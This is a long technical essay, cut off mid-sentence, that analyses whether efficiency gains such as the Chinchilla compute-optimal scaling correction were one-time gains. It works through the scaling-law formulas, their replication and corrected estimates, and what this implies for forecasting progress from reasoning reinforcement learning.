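# Chinchilla, GPUs and instruction tuning as precedents for one-time gains, and what they imply for reasoning RL

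## What makes an efficiency gain a one-time gain?

Machine learning improves partly because developers buy more chips every year and partly because researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each chip. Occasionally an efficiency gain comes all at once, because someone notices that the field has been using too little of some useful input. Results then jump while developers raise that input to a sensible level.

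This has happened several times with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Around 2012, researchers moved training from ordinary processors to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. In 2021 and 2022, developers began to train language models on written instructions and on people's judgments of the answers, which is called instruction tuning. Also in 2022, the AI laboratory DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been training their models on too little text.

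Since late 2024 developers have been scaling up another input, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and models have improved quickly. Some forecasters think these are one-time gains like the earlier ones, and that progress will return to its old pace once reinforcement learning has its proper share of the budget. Others expect the faster pace to last. Both forecasts can fit the same data for a year or two, but after that they diverge enormously.

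### The parts of a training run

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (N), the adjustable numbers inside it. Larger models have hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model processes text in pieces called tokens (D), often a word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the model's predictions slightly better. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

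Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the Chinchilla paper, approximates it as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

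Developers train a model in stages. The first and usually largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Everything afterwards is post-training, including instruction tuning and reasoning RL. In reasoning RL, developers reward the model for reaching checkable answers, for instance in mathematics or programming, so that it learns to work through problems at length. For about a decade, most advances came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model.

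### Measuring a gain in compute

Test scores are a poor way to compare improvements, because ten more points on a mathematics exam and ten more on a general-knowledge quiz need not reflect the same amount of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, before and after adding the improvement, and estimate the compute, C′, that the old method would need to match the improved score. The gain is C′ divided by C, so if the old method needs five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5.

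On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the line slopes upward because more compute produces more capability. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which a hypothetical model that solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train. After a twofold improvement, the same result costs $5 million. Developers usually spend the original sum or more to get a better model, so an efficiency gain tends to show up as a jump in capability.

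The size of a gain measured this way depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the training compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. Many of their figures are lower bounds, because they used other people's published results instead of running their own experiments. The measure also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Asking a model to reason step by step takes no extra training compute, but they estimate that each answer then takes about ten times as much compute to produce.

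Sliding the line to the left assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one, so that the gain is the same for small and large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and treat the gain as a function of compute. They trained small models of two designs, the transformer, which is used in nearly all current language models, and the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5, which takes more compute with either design. The gain from the transformer is therefore scale-dependent. The largest of these models had only about 29 million parameters, so any figure for today's scale is a long extrapolation, but the gap clearly widened within the experiment.

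A single innovation can look like continuing progress if its advantage grows with scale. If every developer had adopted the transformer in 2017, invented nothing since, and kept buying more chips, measured efficiency would have risen every year relative to the LSTM but not relative to the 2017 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the reference method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them, so capability stalls if compute stops growing, even if the algorithms keep improving.

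### Why a neglected input pays so quickly

Parameters and tokens compete for the same compute. Since the bill is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. Either extreme is wasteful. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) separates the two ways of going wrong: with too few tokens the model estimates its parameters badly, and with too few parameters it cannot represent the patterns in the text however much of it there is. Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss as a sum with one term for each failing:

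$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee text exactly. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, the term with D shrinks as it trains on more text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where one percent more parameters would reduce it as much as one percent more tokens. Away from that point, a developer can lower the loss without using more compute by cutting back on the input with the smaller return and increasing the other.

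Suppose, as an invented example, that both exponents are one half and a model's loss is 0.50 above the floor E, with 0.10 from having too few parameters and 0.40 from having too few tokens. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves training compute unchanged, but raises the parameter term to 0.14 and lowers the token term to 0.28, for a total of 0.42. A second such change brings both terms to 0.20, for a total of 0.40, and a third raises the total back to 0.42. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, and the first change gave about three quarters of the possible improvement. With the original proportions, reaching 0.40 would have taken about 2.4 times the compute, so the reallocation had a compute-equivalent gain of 2.4.

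Once the returns are equal, reallocating the budget further doesn't help. The loss then falls only if the budget grows or someone finds a method that changes the constants. The size of the gain from reallocation depends on how uneven the original split was, and under the formula a developer can get that gain only once.

A neglected input is also cheap to expand while it is small. Amodei made this point about reasoning RL in its early months, when raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for very large gains. Such a tenfold increase is tiny next to a training budget in the tens of millions. The logic of equal returns also applies to dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests this in small models.

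### Jump, catch-up phase, lasting change

When progress is plotted against time instead of compute, a gain can have three shapes. In a one-time gain, performance or efficiency jumps and then grows at its earlier rate, so the new line runs above the old one and parallel to it. In a lasting change in growth rate, the line becomes permanently steeper. In a catch-up phase, the line is steeper only while a neglected input grows faster than the total budget, and then it returns to its old slope.

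A catch-up phase ends because an input cannot keep growing faster than the budget it is part of. Suppose an input takes 1 percent of a budget that doubles every year, and developers increase the input tenfold every year. Its share rises to 5 percent after one year and 25 percent after two. A third year at that rate would bring it to 125 percent, so during that year the input's growth must slow to the budget's rate or below. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* applied this reasoning to reasoning RL, whose compute was then growing tenfold every few months while total compute grew about fourfold a year. Capability need not slow by the same amount, since better methods or better data may arrive in the meantime.

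Economists met the same problem earlier. Jones (2002) considers a country that invests an ever larger share of its income. The country grows faster than its long-run rate, and if the share rises at the right pace, this faster growth can look steady for decades. But the share cannot exceed 100%. When it stops rising, growth gradually returns to its long-run rate, though the country remains richer than it would otherwise have been. Jones thought that increases in schooling and in the share of workers doing research had been raising growth in this way for at least fifty years. A long, steady trend is therefore weak evidence that it can continue.

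Slope means different things on the two graphs. On the graph of capability against compute, a steeper line means a scale-dependent gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes innovations that shift this line from innovations that make it steeper, and its main estimates assume that all of them only shift it. On the graph of progress against time, a steeper line means faster growth. A steeper line on the compute graph speeds up progress over time only while compute keeps growing.

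### Sixteen months ahead

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed result halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a discovery that cuts the compute needed fourfold is worth two halvings, or 16 months of progress. If progress then continues at the old rate, the field stays 16 months ahead of where it would have been, whether three or thirty years later.

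The table compares this with the other shapes over three years. Each figure is efficiency as a multiple of the old method's at month 0. In the catch-up column, progress runs at double speed (a halving every 4 months) for 16 months and then returns to the old rate.

| Month | Old trend | One-time fourfold gain | Catch-up phase of 16 months | Double speed for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
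| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 36 | 23 | 91 | 91 | 512 |

After three years, the one-time gain puts the field 4 times ahead of the old trend, while doubling the speed of progress puts it almost 23 times ahead. That second lead is equal to 36 months of progress at the old speed, and it grows by another month every month.

At month 16, all three kinds of gain give the same figure, and the catch-up phase has matched a lasting change at every point so far. Only later data can distinguish them, and even at month 24 they differ by only a factor of two, which is small compared with the measurement uncertainty. Ho and colleagues give an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which would make a fourfold gain equivalent to 10 to 28 months of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, collected estimates of the yearly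 gain in training efficiency and found that their error ranges ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

The old trend is also a difficult baseline to use because it includes earlier jumps. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that a smooth exponential may be a series of separate gains, each of which levels off, with a new one arriving in time to hide the flattening of the last. Its model treats growth in the basic abilities of language models as one such gain and training in reasoning as the next. If that is right, a particular gain can be one-time without the overall rate ever falling, as long as developers keep finding neglected inputs.

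### Four questions for each case

To tell whether an efficiency gain was a one-time gain, we first need to know which input was underused and by how much. The size of the shortfall limits how much reallocation can yield. This limit is easier to state for parameters and tokens, which share a compute budget, than for human instructions, which require labour more than compute.

Next is the size of the gain, which should be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain where the evidence allows. It should come with the task and compute scale at which it was measured, because without them the number could be off by a factor of ten.

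The next question is what stopped the gain. Returns may have become equal, as with parameters and tokens, or the input may have run short. The gain may also have kept growing with scale.

The last question is how fast progress went afterwards, and in which measure. The switch to GPUs shows why the measure matters. It made each operation cheaper, which lowered the dollar cost of any given result, but it did not reduce the number of FLOP that result required.

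## What did Chinchilla correct, and how much did it gain?

Between 2020 and 2022, developers spent nearly all of the growth in their compute budgets on parameters. The largest language models went from 175 billion parameters to more than 500 billion, while the text they processed in training stayed at around 300 billion tokens. Developers were following a published rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, which heavily favoured parameters.

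### The rule of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. They found that the loss falls along power laws, which means that each doubling of an input lowers the loss by the same proportion. Larger models also learned more from each token, so a developer could stop training them earlier. From these measurements the team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, calculated how the best division changes as the compute budget C grows:

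$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

The exponents add up to 1 because C is proportional to N times D. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be 155 times larger and train on only 6.5 times as many tokens.

Ho and colleagues take the ratios of training tokens to parameters in GPT-3 and PaLM as a sign that developers were roughly following the 2020 results. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and, by their count, 1.44 tokens per parameter. Two other models had lower ratios. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or 1.1 per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530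 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 per parameter.

### Three searches for the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the exercise at a larger scale. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

For one estimate, the team trained each size of model four times, with run lengths that differed by up to 16-fold, and tracked the loss throughout. They then found which model had the lowest loss for each amount of compute C. The best parameter count N and the best number of training tokens D both grew as C^0.50.

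For another estimate, the Chinchilla team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens to keep the compute equal. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve. Models on the left are too small, models on the right have had too little text, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget. Across the nine budgets, the best model size N scaled with compute to the power 0.49, and the matching number of training tokens D scaled with compute to the power 0.51.

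Finally, they fitted a formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs and solved it for the best split, which gave 0.46 and 0.54.

All three results imply that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter roughly constant at about 20. The valley method gave similar exponents for N on two other datasets, 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on code. The team also compared two models trained with 10²¹ FLOP, one with about 4.7 billion parameters, as the 2020 rule recommended, and one with about 2.8 billion, the size they chose themselves. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

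The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but that a developer who also has to pay for running the model may sensibly choose a different ratio.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The best model size for Gopher's compute budget was about 67 billion parameters according to the training curves and about 40 billion according to the fitted formula. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a size near the higher estimate for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Gopher.

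Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly to Gopher's 60.0 percent, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied set of language and reasoning problems, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4. On a high-school reading comprehension test, it scored 82.3 percent to Gopher's 71.6. It gained much less on tests of common sense, scoring 80.8 percent to Gopher's 79.2 on one and tying on another. A panel of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, which Chinchilla passed in March 2022.

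Some of the difference has other causes. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch) and stored the parameters more precisely during training. When the team trained 680-million-parameter models on the same text with each setup, Chinchilla's setup clearly did better. Chinchilla also used slightly more compute, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP against 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher by the 6ND approximation. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, because such runs are expensive, so the benchmark scores show that reallocation helped but not precisely how much.

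Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it also needs much less memory and compute for every answer, an advantage that training loss doesn't measure.

### Where the old rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the careful experiments of 2020 had been so far off because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and had taken loss figures from partway through, when the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length.

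Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs, on two datasets. With the 2020 setup, the best N grew as C^0.84 on one dataset and C^0.86 on the other, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly before adjusting it to 0.73 to allow for their very large batches. Porian's team then corrected one suspected error at a time. The figures below are for the first dataset, and the second gave nearly the same.

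The largest single correction was to count the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 paper left this layer out, which understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the study but by about 90 percent for the smallest. Counting the layer lowered the exponent from 0.84 to 0.71.

The next correction was to the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used 3,000 warm-up steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For a small model with a small budget, the best total was often about that many tokens or fewer, so the model was still warming up when its run should have ended, and it needed extra text to finish the warm-up. Making the warm-up proportional to model size lowered the exponent to 0.60.

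The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed mattered little, since giving each run its own schedule moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Porian and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by choosing the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting separately for each model size. With the huge batches of 2020, small models at low budgets had trained for only a few hundred steps. The final exponent was 0.50, with a learning rate that never declined, and the resulting rule predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15 percent at its training budget.

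All of these errors were largest for small models and shrank with scale. They made the best model size for a small compute budget look smaller than it was, while the estimates for larger budgets were more accurate, so the line through the estimates was too steep. Developers then extended that line to models more than a hundred times larger than any in the experiments.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar explanation, mostly by algebra. The 2020 paper's parameter counts left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers hardly matter in a large model, but they make up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song started from Chinchilla's loss formula, in which the best N grows as about C^0.50, removed the embeddings from the count, and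 simulated models of the sizes used in 2020. The fitted exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. They checked the result with five tiny models of up to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

Pearce and Song treat the way parameters were counted as the main cause, whereas in Porian's experiments it explains a bit over a third of the move from 0.84 to 0.50. Porian's evidence is stronger on this point because the runs used about a thousand times as much compute and started from the raw 2020 measurement, which Pearce and Song did not try to explain. Both teams agree that the learning-rate schedule was not the cause.

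The error lasted two years, partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, as the online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests. The essay also suggests that finding the error meant paying for many big runs just to compare settings.

### Deriving the best split

The loss formula from the previous section makes it possible to calculate how much compute a bad split wastes. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, it is

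$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For a fixed budget C, the number of tokens D must equal C/(6N). Putting this into the general formula leaves a loss that depends only on N:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

To find the lowest loss, set the derivative with respect to N to zero. Multiplying by N then gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

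This is the condition of equal returns from the previous section. The two exponents differ slightly, so at the best split the token term is 0.34/0.28, or about 1.2, times the parameter term. Solving for N gives

$$N = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{C}{6N}$$

With the printed constants, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. (The team's own 0.46 and 0.54 come from constants with more decimal places.)

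If a developer always uses the best split, the excess loss (the part above the floor E) shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.154). At that rate, cutting the excess loss by a tenth takes about twice the compute. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large compute-equivalent gains, so small errors in the loss formula cause large errors in the estimated gain.

### Gopher, worked through

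Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula puts its loss 0.303 above the floor, with 0.052 from the parameter term and 0.251 from the token term. The shortage of text therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the gap. One percent more tokens would have reduced Gopher's loss about four times as much as one percent more parameters.

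For the same compute, the best split is about 30 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens. The parameter term then rises to 0.111 and the token term falls to 0.135, so the excess loss is 0.246 instead of 0.303, a ratio of 1.234. Since excess loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.154), a well-balanced model needs 1.234^(1/0.154) = 3.9 times less compute to reach the same loss. It could have matched Gopher's loss with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, using 16 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

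So Gopher used roughly four times as much compute as it needed, according to the printed formula. But that formula conflicts with the rest of the Chinchilla paper. The training curves and the valleys both put the best model for Gopher's budget at roughly 60 to 70 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula, fitted to the same runs, gives a model half that size with more than 90 tokens per parameter. It implies that even Chinchilla was too large and wasted about a sixth of its compute.

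### The replication and the corrected fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a published graph that shows each training run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five outliers with very little text per parameter, and refitted the same formula.

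Besiroglu's team found two faults in the original fit. The first was rounding. The paper prints the token exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the difference inflates the token term by about 13 percent. The second was that the fitting software averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed the second fault, which also explains why the original paper reported an implausibly narrow range for the exponent on N, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had about 400.

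Their corrected formula is

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The table works Gopher through three versions of the formula, using the derivation above.

| At Gopher's compute | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Same fit, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's loss above the floor | 0.303 | 0.274 | 0.182 |
| Best number of parameters | 30 billion | 38 billion | 67 billion |
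| Best number of tokens | 2.8 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 91 | 58 | 18 |
| Loss above the floor at the best split | 0.246 | 0.230 | 0.161 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The main conclusion of the Chinchilla paper still holds after the correction, and the evidence for it is more consistent. In the corrected fit, the best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, which agrees with the estimates from the training curves and the valleys. The best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter. By this formula, the split between parameters and tokens in Chinchilla, which DeepMind sized using the other methods, is almost exactly the best for its compute budget.

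However, the corrected formula halves the estimated gain from reallocation. Its token term falls faster as text increases and its loss floor is higher, so less of Gopher's loss comes from its shortage of text.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. Gopher and its ideal counterpart differ by only 0.021 in loss, about twice the error in reading a single point off the graph. The fit uses models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and Gopher was more than 15 times larger. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit. The formula itself adds further doubt because it treats the effects of too few parameters and too little data as independent. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula in which they interact. When fitted to a full set of training runs, the two formulas predicted distant runs about equally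 well, with errors of 2.5 and 2.3. With a reduced set, the Chinchilla formula's error rose to 9.8, while the other formula's was 1.6.

### Two or four?

Published estimates of the gain range from about 1.6x to 4x. Most of the spread comes from the choice of constants and the choice of pre-Chinchilla baseline.

Ho and colleagues took the lowest loss achievable under the 2020 results and estimated how much compute Chinchilla's rule would need to match it. They found that the rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM. They chose PaLM as the upper end because it was probably trained before the new rule was known, which was unlikely for GPT-4. The gain grows with scale because the two rules diverge as compute budgets rise. Their paper appeared a month before the replication, so its figures very likely use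 the original constants.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. Their "2023 compute" is the trend for notable models, which is far below the largest runs of that year. An earlier version of the work, summarised in *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, places the same trend at 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. With growth of 4.1 times a year, that implies about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, roughly one fortieth of Gopher's budget.

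At that scale 3.7 is a large gain, and Gundlach and colleagues get it by assuming that developers had followed the 2020 rule, N ∝ C^0.73, exactly. For Gopher's budget, that rule gives about 720 billion parameters and 116 billion tokens, a far more lopsided model than anyone built. Against that baseline, their formula gives a gain of about 13. They also used the rounded constants. With the corrected ones, the 3.7 becomes about 2.3 and the 13 becomes about 6.

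The field's gain depends on the models developers were training, so neither of these calculations measures it directly. The next table gives the compute-equivalent gain from moving to the best split for four of those models and for Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain, printed constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
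| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The forum post *algorithmic improvement is probably faster than scaling now* estimated by eye that Chinchilla was worth a factor of at least 4. A commenter redid the comparison with the corrected scaling law and got only 1.6 to 2 at the scale of the models of the time, which agrees with the corrected column.

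The lower range is the better estimate, because the higher figures depend either on constants that Hoffmann's team has acknowledged were wrong or on a baseline more extreme than real practice. The best single estimate of the gain is therefore about twofold for a typical large model of 2021 and threefold for the most lopsided ones. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a twofold gain gives a lead of about 8 months, half the lead from the fourfold gain in the previous section.

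## Was the Chinchilla gain bounded, and did progress return to its earlier rate?

Whether Chinchilla's roughly twofold gain was bounded depends on what developers would have built without it. The 2020 rule for splitting compute between model size and training data gets further from the best split as compute increases, so developers who followed it strictly would have wasted more compute each year.

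### The gain over the 2020 rule

Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain as a function of compute, M(C). They start from the 2020 rule with its constants filled in:

$$N = 3.6\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6\times10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

Putting these values into the Chinchilla loss formula, with its printed constants, gives the loss L that an obedient developer reaches with compute C. A developer who always uses the best split can reach the same loss with 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. Dividing C by that amount gives the compute-equivalent gain:

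$$M(C) = C \left(\frac{26.81}{C^{0.2482}} + \frac{0.01897}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}$$

The first fraction in the brackets comes from having too few parameters and the second from having too few tokens. The 2020 rule adds parameters much faster than tokens, so the first fraction soon becomes small while the second hardly shrinks.

The table shows this calculation at several budgets. The last column uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu's team, and the last row uses PaLM's budget.

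| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens per parameter | Gain, printed constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 0.12 | 18 | 7.7 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 trillion | 0.08 | 26 | 10 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is within the range of the 2020 experiments, the two rules give almost the same model size. They differ substantially only at scales that Kaplan's team had not tried.

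For large budgets, Gundlach and colleagues drop the first fraction and simplify the formula to M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508. This underestimates the gain for the training runs of this period. At 10²² FLOP it gives 0.9, which would make the Chinchilla split worse than the old one, and at 10²⁴ it gives 9.5 instead of 18. The missing fraction is still about a tenth of the sum in the brackets at 10²⁴ FLOP, and raising that sum to the power of 6.5 magnifies the omission. The simplified formula does show that at large budgets the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute, without a ceiling, so a run a hundred times larger has about ten times the gain.

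### The models developers really built

Nobody followed the rule that far. For PaLM's compute budget, it prescribes 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens, but Google trained a 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens. The rule gives about 510 billion parameters for GPT-3's budget, 720 billion for Gopher's and 1.1 trillion for Megatron-Turing NLG's. Those models had 175, 280 and 530 billion, so all four were about a quarter to half of the prescribed size. Cost is a likely reason, since a model with 2.3 trillion parameters takes up 4.6 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

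By the printed constants PaLM's split wasted a factor of 3.6, against 26 for the model that the rule prescribes, and by the corrected constants 1.7 against 10. (The rule itself is partly a reconstruction. Ho and colleagues, working from the loss formula in the same 2020 paper, thought PaLM's 1.44 tokens per parameter was close to what it recommends, while Gundlach's version gives 0.08.)

If developers had kept PaLM's 1.44 tokens per parameter as their budgets grew, they would have wasted about the same share of their compute at every scale. In the corrected loss formula, the exponents on N and D are nearly equal (0.348 and 0.366), so a larger budget shrinks the parameter term and the token term at almost the same rate. The compute-equivalent gain from moving to the best split therefore barely changes, from 1.8 at 10²² FLOP to 1.7 at both PaLM's budget and 10²⁶ FLOP. The waste would have grown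 with budget if developers had instead followed a scaling rule with the wrong exponent.

The correction also left little to gain from a second one. The loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, and by the same formula a developer who trains on twice or half the best number of tokens per parameter wastes only about 4 percent of the compute. So the gain was bounded for the models that developers were building, at about twofold for most of them, and a developer could get nearly all of it with one new model.

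### More tokens per parameter than Chinchilla

Chinchilla's rule of 20 training tokens per parameter doesn't account for the cost of running the model, which rises with the model's size but not with the amount of text it was trained on. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save money by training a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Meta did this with Llama 3, its open model family of 2024. According to the online tutorial *Scaling laws*, Meta judged its largest model to be about the compute-optimal size but trained the smaller ones far longer, because they then outperform compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run. The 8-billion-parameter version processed more than 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio, it would have processed 160 billion.

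Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The corrected loss formula predicts that a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would have reached the same loss with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but that model would have needed roughly four times as much compute to run. The formula is only a rough guide this far from the ratios that DeepMind tested. Still, it suggests that Meta deliberately gave up a factor of more than five in training efficiency, compared with the factor of two that DeepMind lost by mistake with Gopher.

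Other developers have made the same trade. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that models are consistently smaller than they would be under Chinchilla's rule and are trained for longer. It estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to get the same results. Reasoning RL strengthens the incentive to train smaller models for longer, because the model has to generate many attempts at problems during training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, write that frontier models are now up to 100 times overtrained by Chinchilla's standard, which would mean up to around 2,000 tokens per parameter.

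Published recommendations for tokens per parameter have also diverged. Thompson's (2023) running list of recommendations from scaling studies includes about 190 from the company Mosaic in December 2023, about 30 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek a month later, and as few as 8 from a February 2024 study of mixture-of-experts models. Such a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so its ratio also depends on which parameters one counts.

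Measured by training loss alone, many models since 2024 have been less efficient than Chinchilla. The Chinchilla gain may not show up in later training runs because some developers understood it and chose to give it up.

### An eight-month halving time

The usual estimate of the earlier rate of progress is the 8-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites their study for a yearly efficiency gain of two- to sixfold.

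Ho's team collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with the size, training text and publication date of each. Each model also had a score for predicting one of three standard texts, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called the Penn Treebank. The team then fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula in which algorithmic progress works as if it multiplied a model's parameters and tokens by an amount that grows exponentially over time:

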